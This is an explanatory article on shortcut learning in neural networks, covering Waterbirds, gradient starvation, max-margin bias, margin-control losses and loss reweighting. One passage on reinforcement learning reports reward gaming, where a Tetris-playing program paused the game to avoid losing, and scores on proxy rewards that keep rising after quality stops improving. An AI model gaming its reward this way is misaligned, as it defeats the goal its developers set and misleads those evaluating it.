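# Shortcut learning and overtraining: why extra training can increase reliance on surface patterns that do not generalise

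## Shortcuts, core features and the meanings of overtraining

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gives right answers for a reason that stops working outside its training data. A model is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. If some incidental pattern accompanies the right answer in nearly every example, a model can score very well by predicting from the pattern alone, then fail on data where the pattern no longer accompanies the answer. Overtraining, broadly, is training that continues after a model has nearly learned its task. A practical question for people who train models is whether this extra training increases the model's reliance on such patterns, reduces it or does not change it.

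Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model that detects grass will label most cow photographs correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In the cow example, grass is a *shortcut*, a feature or rule that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the conditions where developers want the model to work. The cow's body is the *core feature*, whose relation to the answer holds across those conditions.

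The phenomenon had older names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's face. The 2020 paper added a way to distinguish shortcuts from the other rules a model might learn. Some rules fail even on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when conditions change, while the intended rule still works after the change. To show this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in those pictures indicated that the researchers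 intended it to use shape. It used position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

Which feature counts as core therefore depends on the task. If a model were meant to classify habitats, the grass would be the core feature and the cow the distraction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with an example about birds. It also reserves the word "shortcut" for a *spurious correlation* in the data that a model uses. Many experimenters instead call the spuriously correlated feature itself the shortcut, whether or not a model uses it. They measure *shortcut reliance* separately, by how much the model's answers change or its accuracy falls when they remove the shortcut or make it conflict with the core feature.

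### The Waterbirds images

Much of the research uses the same set of images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographed birds onto scenes of water or forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

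The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The shortcut gives the right answer in the *majority groups* (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) and the wrong answer in the rarer *minority groups*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. After 300 passes through the training images, a standard image network classified all of them correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent.

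*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that does not quite cover Waterbirds. Under this definition, a feature is spurious if it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none during deployment. But a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird. Given a clear view of the body, the background adds no information even in training, so on a strict reading Waterbirds contains no spurious feature. Networks still rely on the background, so the broader definition given above is safer.

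### Training and testing

The *loss* measures a model's error during training and is large when the model's answer is far from the right one. *Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training examples. For a language model, the loss on a text is the sum, over its tokens (words or pieces of words), of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. *Gradient descent* minimises the loss by repeatedly calculating which direction of change in each weight would lower it, then moving all the weights a small step that way. In a classifier, this also changes each example's *margin*, which is how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary where the model's answer changes.

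An *epoch* is one pass through the training examples. If each step uses one example, ten epochs over 5,000 examples take as many steps as one epoch over 50,000, so "longer training" can mean more repetition or more data. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. *Early stopping* means ending training, or choosing a checkpoint, before the training loss reaches its minimum.

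Language models are usually trained in two stages. *Pretraining* fits the model to a huge and varied body of text, and *fine-tuning* then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

An *in-distribution* test uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, and an *out-of-distribution* test uses examples drawn differently. The most direct out-of-distribution test for shortcuts is the *conflict test*, which uses only examples where the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to look only at whether the largest number is odd or even, which gave the right answer in up to 90 per cent of the training examples. Single-layer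 networks trained on data where the shortcut held at least 70 per cent of the time averaged between 90 and 100 per cent on a test where the shortcut was always right, but between 1 and 20 per cent on the conflict test, where it was always wrong. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so scores near zero mean that the model is following the shortcut.

### When a correlation becomes a shortcut

Whether a model relies on a feature that correlates with the label depends heavily on how hard that feature is to learn compared with the core feature. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* using pictures in two halves. The bottom half held the core feature, for instance a coat or a dress. The top half held a second image that matched the label perfectly throughout training. Once the network had learned the task, they tested it with the top half blanked out.

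Accuracy stayed at 98.95 per cent when the top half showed aeroplanes and cars, but fell to 50.75 per cent, about chance, when it showed handwritten zeros and ones. Both networks had scored above 99 per cent on ordinary held-out pictures. The results differed because the digits are easier to classify than the clothes, while the aeroplanes and cars are harder. Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by counting how many layers a network needs before its answer settles, which averaged 6.8 for the aeroplanes and cars, 3.9 for the clothes and 2.2 for the digits. A second pairing gave nearly the same result. In a third, the easier feature reduced accuracy to 69 per cent, with a wide spread between runs.

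How hard a feature is to learn depends on the model. A white patch whose position reveals the label misleads a network that registers position, but not one that discards it. The easier feature also need not be the more reliable one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the paper's synthetic data, the core feature was right 90 per cent of the time and a second feature 85 per cent. When the second feature's signal was made 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

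Ease of learning only partly explains why models rely on shortcuts. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) constructed tasks in which a simple linear rule could predict every label from the core feature, while the shortcut was sometimes wrong. Models trained by gradient descent still gave the shortcut some weight, simply because it matched the label in most of the training examples. A feature that is harder to learn is less likely to become a shortcut, but it still can.

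### Three uses of the word "overtraining"

In fine-tuning, overtraining means too many passes, or epochs, over a small set of examples. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that with 5,000 examples, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after two epochs and then rose, yet the judged quality of the models' answers on the task held steady. However, one 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of following general instructions fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training steps, repeating fewer examples more often gave better scores on hard reasoning problems.

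In pretraining, "overtraining" refers to the amount of text. A rule of thumb from 2022 puts the best use of a fixed training budget at about 20 tokens per parameter (weight). Llama-3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which is about 95 times the rule. The term is not a criticism in this usage, since developers overtrain small models on purpose because they take little computing power to run. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, calculate that overtraining becomes the best use of computing power once the budget includes generating many answers from the finished model.

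Pretraining on extra text can harm a model's later adaptation, which Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call *catastrophic overtraining* in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They compared two checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, one from 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and one from 3 trillion. The later checkpoint performed better before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was more than 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks. Their explanation, which does not involve shortcuts, is that long pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to any change in its weights.

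In reinforcement learning, overtraining has another meaning. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Overtraining means optimising the score for so long that it keeps rising after the quality has stopped improving. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. They count such loopholes as shortcuts. These loopholes do resemble shortcuts learned from labelled examples, but they come from a flaw in the scoring rule rather than an imbalance in the examples.

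Several related phenomena are easy to mistake for growing shortcut reliance. In classical overfitting, accuracy falls on new in-distribution examples. A model that relies on a shortcut can keep that accuracy high, as the 97.3 per cent on Waterbirds shows. The two problems can overlap, though. On its worst group, the same network classified every training image correctly but only 60 per cent of new ones, which is overfitting within that group. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills during new training. The falling instruction-following score looks like forgetting, since it gives no evidence that the model had begun to use a surface cue on its new task. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It is a change in conduct and does not by itself show which features a model uses. In *grokking*, a model generalises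 long after its training loss has levelled off, so stopping early would miss the gain.

### What "more reliance" can mean

A report that longer training made a model rely more on the background could mean three things: the shortcut's weight inside the model rose, that weight rose relative to the core feature's, or accuracy fell on examples where the shortcut misleads. In the simplest model that Nagarajan and colleagues study, one of these can be true without the others.

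That model has two inputs, each either +1 or −1. The core input always matches the label, and the background input matches it, say, 95 per cent of the time. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and gradient descent (in very small steps, on an exponential loss) starts from weights of zero. The weights then develop as follows:

| Core weight | Background weight | Background relative to core | Accuracy on conflict examples |
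|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.15 | 100% |

The background weight never stops growing, though it levels off just above 1.47. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its ratio to the core weight falls very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. Conflict accuracy does not change, because the core weight is larger than the background weight from the first step. A report of "more reliance" would therefore be true of the background weight, false of the ratio and meaningless for conflict accuracy.

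For a linear model, the ratio of the weights is more useful, since multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the model's answers. In a deep network, no single weight represents the background, so researchers measure reliance on it from the model's behaviour. Hermann and colleagues compare how closely a model's answers follow the shortcut with how closely they follow the core feature. They then subtract the result of the same comparison for the best possible classifier, because some use of the weaker feature can be correct when neither feature is perfect.

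Conflict accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. On Waterbirds, standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 per cent after one epoch and 60.0 per cent after 300. By this measure, more training greatly reduced reliance on the shortcut. But the longer run had also fitted all 56 waterbirds on land. A network can do this by what *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls *memorising*, which means fitting examples through patterns that do not carry over to new images. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from better use of the bird's body.

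A fall in conflict accuracy is ambiguous too. If further training damages a model's ability to use the core feature without strengthening the shortcut, its conflict accuracy drops towards chance. On a task with two possible answers, such damage alone could explain a drop from 90 to 50 per cent. A model whose accuracy drops to 5 per cent, however, must be following the shortcut, or something closely tied to it, to be wrong so consistently.

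## How gradient descent learns a shortcut and keeps it

In Nagarajan and colleagues' two-input model, the classifier relies more on the core feature than on the shortcut from the first step of training, because both inputs have the same size. But many shortcuts give a stronger signal than the core feature, as a background does when it fills most of a photograph, and gradient descent then learns the shortcut first. How long the model continues to rely more on the shortcut depends on how hard the core feature is to compute and whether the model has another way to fit the minority examples.

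### The first step

In this version of the two-input model, the shortcut input has size *B*. The core input still equals the label *y*, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut input equals *By* with probability *p* and −*By* otherwise. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label. If the core weight is *c* and the shortcut weight is *s*, the margin is *c* + *Bs* for a majority example and *c* − *Bs* for a minority example.

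Both weights start at zero, so the model outputs zero on every example, and all examples influence the first step equally. That step changes each weight in proportion to the average of its input times the label over the training examples. For the core weight, that average is *y* × *y* = 1. For the shortcut weight, majority examples contribute *B* and minority examples −*B*, so the average is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*B* = *B*(2*p* − 1).

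With *p* = 0.9 and *B* = 10, the shortcut weight grows eight times as fast as the core weight. The difference in their effects on the output is larger still, because the model multiplies the shortcut weight by an input of size 10. After a step that brings the core weight to 0.01, the shortcut weight is 0.08, and their contributions to the output are 0.01 and 0.8. The model now gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Training has increased its reliance on the shortcut, which was zero before the first step.

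More generally, the shortcut dominates after the first step if *B*²(2*p* − 1) is greater than 1. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) proved a result with a condition of the same form for very wide networks. If the strength of the shortcut multiplied by (2*p* − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, there is an initial period in which the expected margin is positive on every majority example and negative on every minority example.

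They also trained an image network on Waterbirds and tracked its response to landbirds on land backgrounds, to the birds alone, and to the backgrounds alone. The response to the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than the response to the birds. However, the theorem guarantees only that the initial period exists, not that it lasts.

### Gradient starvation

After the first step, the examples no longer have equal influence. Under the logistic loss, the usual loss for a classifier with two answers, an example with margin *m* influences the next step in proportion to 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut fits the majority examples, they therefore contribute very little to further learning. Most of them also contain the core feature, which the model would learn from them if it still got them wrong.

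*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* and treated it as partly useful. A network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual examples, which may help it generalise. However, it also fails to learn features that are rare but very informative.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the fully trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, linearised network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled.

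It also demonstrates the effect with a small network and two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points then opened a narrow gap between the classes, so that the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to separate them. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Training for longer did not strengthen the neglected feature, and several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not help either.

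No training point in that experiment contradicted the easier feature. When some examples contradict it, starvation is incomplete, as the linear model with *p* = 0.9 and *B* = 10 shows. As the shortcut weight grows, the loss on the minority examples rises, and so does their influence on training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, under exponential loss, the shortcut's contribution *Bs* never exceeds ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 1.10 here. At that value, the minority and majority examples push the shortcut weight equally hard in opposite directions.

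The core weight has no such limit, because both groups increase it. If *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the core weight passes 1.10 at about *t* = 3.3. Accuracy on a conflict test is zero until then and 100 per cent afterwards. A head start of eight to one therefore disappears quickly when the core feature is simple and the model has no other inputs.

### A core feature that is harder to compute

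A difference in availability has a more lasting effect in nonlinear networks. Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer and proved that the bias towards the more available feature is absent with linear hidden units but present with ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In their experiments, adding layers increased the bias.

They found the same bias in images. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave evidence about the label. When both shapes were equally reliable, a standard image network relied more on the circle the larger it was. When the circle was several times more available than the square, the network favoured it even where it was less reliable. These measurements come from trained networks, so they show that the bias exists after training but not whether it was still growing.

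LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the whole process mathematically. Each example is a list of *d* values, each either +1 or −1. Under the core rule, exclusive-or (XOR), the label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. Either value alone gives no information about the label. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining values are random. The network has one layer of ReLU units and trains on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them.

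The proof divides training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each hidden unit has a weight on the shortcut input and a weight on its own output, and at the start the signs of the two match only by chance. Training makes them match in every unit, so that every unit moves the network's answer towards the shortcut's value.
- **Phase Ib** is also brief. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow at a similar proportional rate, but they also receive a fixed push at each step that is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of about √*d*. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is simply the shortcut's value on nearly all inputs.
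- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly, though they do not stop. The same large margins suppress the growth of the XOR weights, and the suppression strengthens as the shortcut grows.

The theorem covers about as many training steps as a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. At the end of those steps, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority group and zero on the minority group as *d* increases. The shortcut's weight grows throughout, while conflict accuracy reaches its minimum early and stays there. The theorem does not cover much longer training.

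It also assumes an extremely strong correlation. The minority share λ must be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. Only Phase II needs this assumption. There, the shortcut weights keep growing only while the typical margin is below ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 if 10 per cent of the examples are in the minority. Above that limit, the errors on minority examples outweigh the small remaining gains on the majority, and the shortcut weights begin to shrink.

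LaBonte and Muthukumar's evidence for moderate correlations is weaker, consisting of simulations and a calculation for a single idealised unit. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. With larger minority shares, the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some hidden units came to represent XOR, but others continued to represent the shortcut.

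In the single-unit calculation, the delay grows as the minority share shrinks. Suppose the shortcut weight has reached its limit and the XOR weight starts at 0.001. The XOR weight then catches up after about 18 units of time if one example in ten is in the minority, 84 if it is one in a hundred, and 570 if it is one in a thousand. The evidence therefore suggests that, for moderate correlations, reliance on the shortcut grows and then declines. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same order on coloured handwritten digits, where a network learned the colour first and the digit became dominant only later.

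### Why zero training loss does not remove the shortcut

Most models train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, so they can memorise them. A model can therefore reach almost no training loss without learning the core feature, even though the shortcut gives the wrong answer on the minority examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, even for a linear model whose core feature predicts the label perfectly.

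They used the same kind of data as in the first-step calculation, with *p* = 0.9 and *B* = 10, but added 298 inputs of random noise, making 300 in all. They trained on 1,000 examples, about 100 of them in the minority. In the test data they reversed the correlation, so that the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. After 50,000 epochs the training loss was around a billionth and the model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40 per cent, worse than guessing.

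The model scored low because it used the shortcut for the majority group and fitted the minority training examples through their noise. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90 per cent in the majority group and about 30 per cent in the minority group. Without the noise inputs, the core weight would have overtaken the shortcut almost at once. With them, gradient descent can also reduce the loss on a minority example by fitting its noise. A step on one example raises that example's margin in proportion to the sum of its squared inputs. The core input contributes 1 to that sum, and the noise inputs together contribute about 298. The core input has the advantage of being shared by every example, but that advantage is small when there are few minority examples and many noise inputs.

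This also helps explain why Hermann and colleagues found so little bias in linear models. Their data contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise the exceptions.

Training for longer does not correct the solution, because of the direction in which the weights grow. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights never stop growing. The proportions between them approach those of the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

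A small example shows why that solution can favour the shortcut. Suppose 10 of 200 training examples are minority examples, with 1,000 noise inputs and a shortcut of size 10. A model that uses only the core feature needs a core weight of 1, so the sum of its squared weights is 1 and every margin is 1.

Now consider a model that ignores the core feature:

1. It gives the shortcut a weight of 0.3. This adds 3 to the margin of each majority example and subtracts 3 from the margin of each minority example.
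2. It sets the noise weights by multiplying each minority example's noise by its label, adding up the results and scaling the total so that every minority example gains about 5. The minority margins are now about 2.
3. The majority margins hardly change. Their noise is unrelated to the noise of the minority examples, so the effect on them averages zero and is typically about 0.5 in either direction.

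The sum of squares is 0.09 for the shortcut weight and about 0.25 for the noise weights, or 0.34 in total. The model has reached larger margins with a sum of squares about a third as large. But on a new minority example, the noise is different and contributes nothing on average. The margin is then about −3, so the model gets the example wrong.

The true max-margin solution can mix the core feature, the shortcut and the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature if the minority is less than a tenth of the data, the number of inputs is large relative to the minority, and *B* is large enough. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50 per cent. The result also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so the problem does not require an oversized model. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not guarantee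 this outcome for 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, and the evidence for that case comes from the experiment. Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence on the shortcut when they penalised large weights and when they replaced the linear model with a neural network.

The model comes to favour the shortcut early in training, and this preference then persists without growing. Tens of thousands of further epochs do not remove it, because the model has already reduced the loss on the exceptions by memorising them.

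### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why gradient descent keeps some weight on a shortcut even when the core feature is fully predictive. The first, which they call a *geometric skew*, arises without any separate noise inputs.

Their example uses handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They represented each digit by a large number of random features and added one more input as the shortcut. They found that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the training set grows, perhaps because larger sets contain more difficult cases. Fitting only the minority examples through the digit features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole set that way. The solution with the smallest weights uses the shortcut for the majority and the digit features to correct the minority.

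The ratio *r* is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority through the digit features, divided by the size needed to fit every example that way. For a shortcut of size 1, and ignoring small correction terms, the max-margin solution gives the shortcut a weight between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. If *r* is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. If *r* is 0.8, the shortcut weight is at most 0.25. A stronger correlation leaves fewer minority examples, which lowers *r* and raises the lower limit on the shortcut weight.

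The bounds describe where training ends up, so a geometric skew is a reason the shortcut persists. But a positive shortcut weight does not always cause mistakes. Puli and colleagues give an example with a positive weight and 100 per cent test accuracy. Whether the weight causes mistakes depends on its size relative to the weight on the core feature, which is why they compare the two in their own theorem.

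The second reason, a *statistical skew*, depends only on how many examples are in each group. Suppose the core feature looks the same in the majority and minority groups, so that there is no geometric skew. The max-margin solution then ignores the shortcut. Gradient descent still gives the shortcut weight at the first step, when the update is *B*(2*p* − 1), and takes an extremely long time to make that weight negligible. The gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the proportions between the weights change more and more slowly.

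Nagarajan and colleagues' proof of the 1/ln *t* decline also shows how the decline depends on the correlation. The shortcut's contribution, as a share of the core feature's, is at most a constant times ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/ln *t*. For *p* = 0.9, the numerator is ln 9, or about 2.2. The table shows this upper bound, with the constant set to 1, beside the exact ratio for the two-input model with *B* = 1.

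| Training time *t* | Upper bound, up to a constant | Exact ratio in the two-input model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A thousand times more training halves the ratio, and halving it again takes a million times more. Relative reliance on the shortcut does decline, but too slowly to be useful in practice. The decline doesn't affect accuracy in the two-input model, but in a harder task the remaining shortcut weight could still determine some answers.

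Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in neural networks, using data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They made two versions of each image, one in which an added shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed, then duplicated the agreeing versions until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Exact copies add no new points to fit, so they leave the max-margin solution unchanged, just as giving rare examples extra weight does. Yet networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy when the shortcut changed than networks trained on the balanced one, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs.

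### Losses that favour equal margins

In the noise experiment, the majority examples had larger margins than the minority examples because the shortcut helped the majority and hurt the minority. The logistic loss allows this difference because it keeps falling as margins grow. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that reach their minimum at a chosen margin and rise beyond it. To lower such a loss, a model has to bring the two groups' margins closer together.

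They support this with a simple theorem. In the linear task, if there are more training examples than input dimensions, a classifier that gives every example exactly the same margin must use only the core feature, because using the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others.

One of Puli and colleagues' four losses follows the logistic loss up to the chosen margin, then rises as its mirror image. Another adds a penalty on the square of the model's output. *Gradient Starvation* had already proposed this penalty, under the name *spectral decoupling*, to stop a strong feature from holding back a weak one. Puli and colleagues argue that equal margins better explain why the penalty works, because the assumptions behind the earlier theory fail in their linear task but the penalty still removes the shortcut there.

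They tested the losses on Waterbirds and two other standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs.

| Dataset | Standard training | Four margin-control losses |
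|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

For these results, the researchers used group labels on a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When they did this without group labels, every margin-control loss still beat standard training, by 5 to 19 percentage points. However, there were only two runs, and the standard training result on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the gains on CelebA are less certain than those on Waterbirds. Even the best-scoring models misclassify about a fifth of the worst group.

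Ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. On CelebA, a run with a high learning rate (the size of each step) and strong weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) had a worst-group accuracy 20 points higher than a run with a lower rate. The better run reached its best checkpoint at epoch 13, with similar losses in both groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings make training too unstable to maximise the margins. The loss curves fit this explanation, but the researchers did not isolate it from the settings' other effects.

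### Shortcuts that remain when margins are limited

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins are only part of the cause. Their analysis uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), a function that describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, so the network's output can be split into separate components, called eigenfunctions. The network learns each one at a rate set by a number called its eigenvalue.

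The error in each component shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63 per cent of the error remains in the slower component when 1 per cent remains in the faster one. Lim and colleagues studied linear networks trained on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that the shortcut defines. They proved that components aligned with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the clusters are at comparable distances from the origin. This explains why the networks learn the shortcut faster early in training.

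Lim and colleagues also calculated the weights after convergence under squared-error loss. These still depend on how common each cluster is, so not every component eventually reaches the right size. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster that makes up a fraction π of the data has weight π/(*v* + π), where *v* is the average variance within clusters.

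With a within-cluster variance of 0.5, a cluster containing 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one containing 5 per cent gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The variance within clusters therefore preserves the shortcut's advantage. When the points in each cluster are nearly identical, the model can fit rare and common clusters almost equally well.

As a margin-control loss penalises the squared output more strongly, the proportions between the weights approach those of squared-error training, which still favours the common clusters. Limiting the margins can therefore leave a shortcut in place. Puli and colleagues' theorem about equal margins is consistent with this, because their core input equals the label exactly and can give every example the same margin. A linear model usually cannot do this on scattered data. The shortcut persists in both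 results, but because of different properties of the task.

Lim and colleagues also examined a standard image network on Waterbirds and CelebA. They inferred the rule the network was following from its test predictions, and found that this rule matched the components with large eigenvalues more closely than the true labels did. This agrees with the linear theory, but the evidence is indirect, because the researchers identified the rule by hand from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

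### Changing what the model has to predict

All these explanations concern *discriminative* classifiers, which are trained to predict a label from an input. Such a classifier can lower its loss while representing only what it needs to get the label right. A *generative* classifier instead learns how probable an input is for each label. It classifies a new input by choosing the label that makes the input most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. To model a photograph of a waterbird well, it has to represent both the bird and the background.

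In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared generative classifiers with standard training on five datasets. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and for text they used small language models that receive the label before the text. They trained every model from scratch and selected checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, without using group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4 per cent for the generative classifier and 32.2 per cent for standard training. The figure for standard training is well below the one Puli and colleagues report, probably in part because the model was trained from scratch. The generative classifiers also did better out of distribution on the other four datasets.

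The image models differed in design and size as well as in objective. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger discriminative networks on Waterbirds and found no improvement, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the difference in design could still be one.

The CivilComments experiment is a cleaner test because it used the same architecture and number of parameters for both objectives. Predicting the label from the text gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7 per cent, and predicting the text from the label gave 61.4 per cent. Training a model to predict both the text and its label, without showing it the label first, gave 35.4 per cent. The benefit therefore came from modelling the text separately for each label, not from learning to model text in general. However, in-distribution accuracy fell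 from 91.4 to 79.8 per cent.

Measurements during training support the starvation account. In the discriminative model, the gradients from majority examples quickly shrank to almost zero, while those from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the gradients from the two groups stayed similar and rose slightly over time, because a model can always make a text a little more probable. The majority examples therefore kept providing information after the model could classify them. The experiment compares training objectives rather than lengths of training, so it does not show that a generative classifier relies less on shortcuts as training continues.

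The generative approach is not always better either. Li and colleagues compared simple linear versions of the two methods on artificial data with a core feature, a shortcut and many noise inputs. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut, even with only 16 training examples. The discriminative method needed thousands of examples to reduce its shortcut weight. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse both in and out of distribution. It gives more weight to features that match the label consistently, so it protects against a shortcut only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

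## How long training cancels the extra weight given to rare examples

A shortcut survives training largely because few examples contradict it, so the usual correction is to make those minority examples count for more. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each minority example by a *multiplier*. *Upsampling* draws minority examples more often, which has the same effect on average. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. All three can work well early in training, but if the model can fit every example, further training weakens the correction and sometimes removes it.

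### The effect early in training

In the two-input model with *p* = 0.9, a multiplier of 9 on the minority examples gives the two groups equal total influence. In the first step, the majority raises the shortcut weight by exactly as much as the minority lowers it, so it stays at zero. The core weight grows, but because the groups' margins remain equal, the shortcut weight stays at zero in every later step too.

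Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, observed the early effect in a small image network. They trained it on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Under standard training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With loss multipliers inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it could tell all four digits apart by about step 70.

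In their simplified mathematical model, if the common classes have 100 times as many examples as the rare ones, standard training takes 10 times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. With suitable multipliers, it takes about 1.3 times as long. Both versions end with identical outputs on the training examples. The model concerns rare classes, not shortcut groups, and does not cover accuracy on new data.

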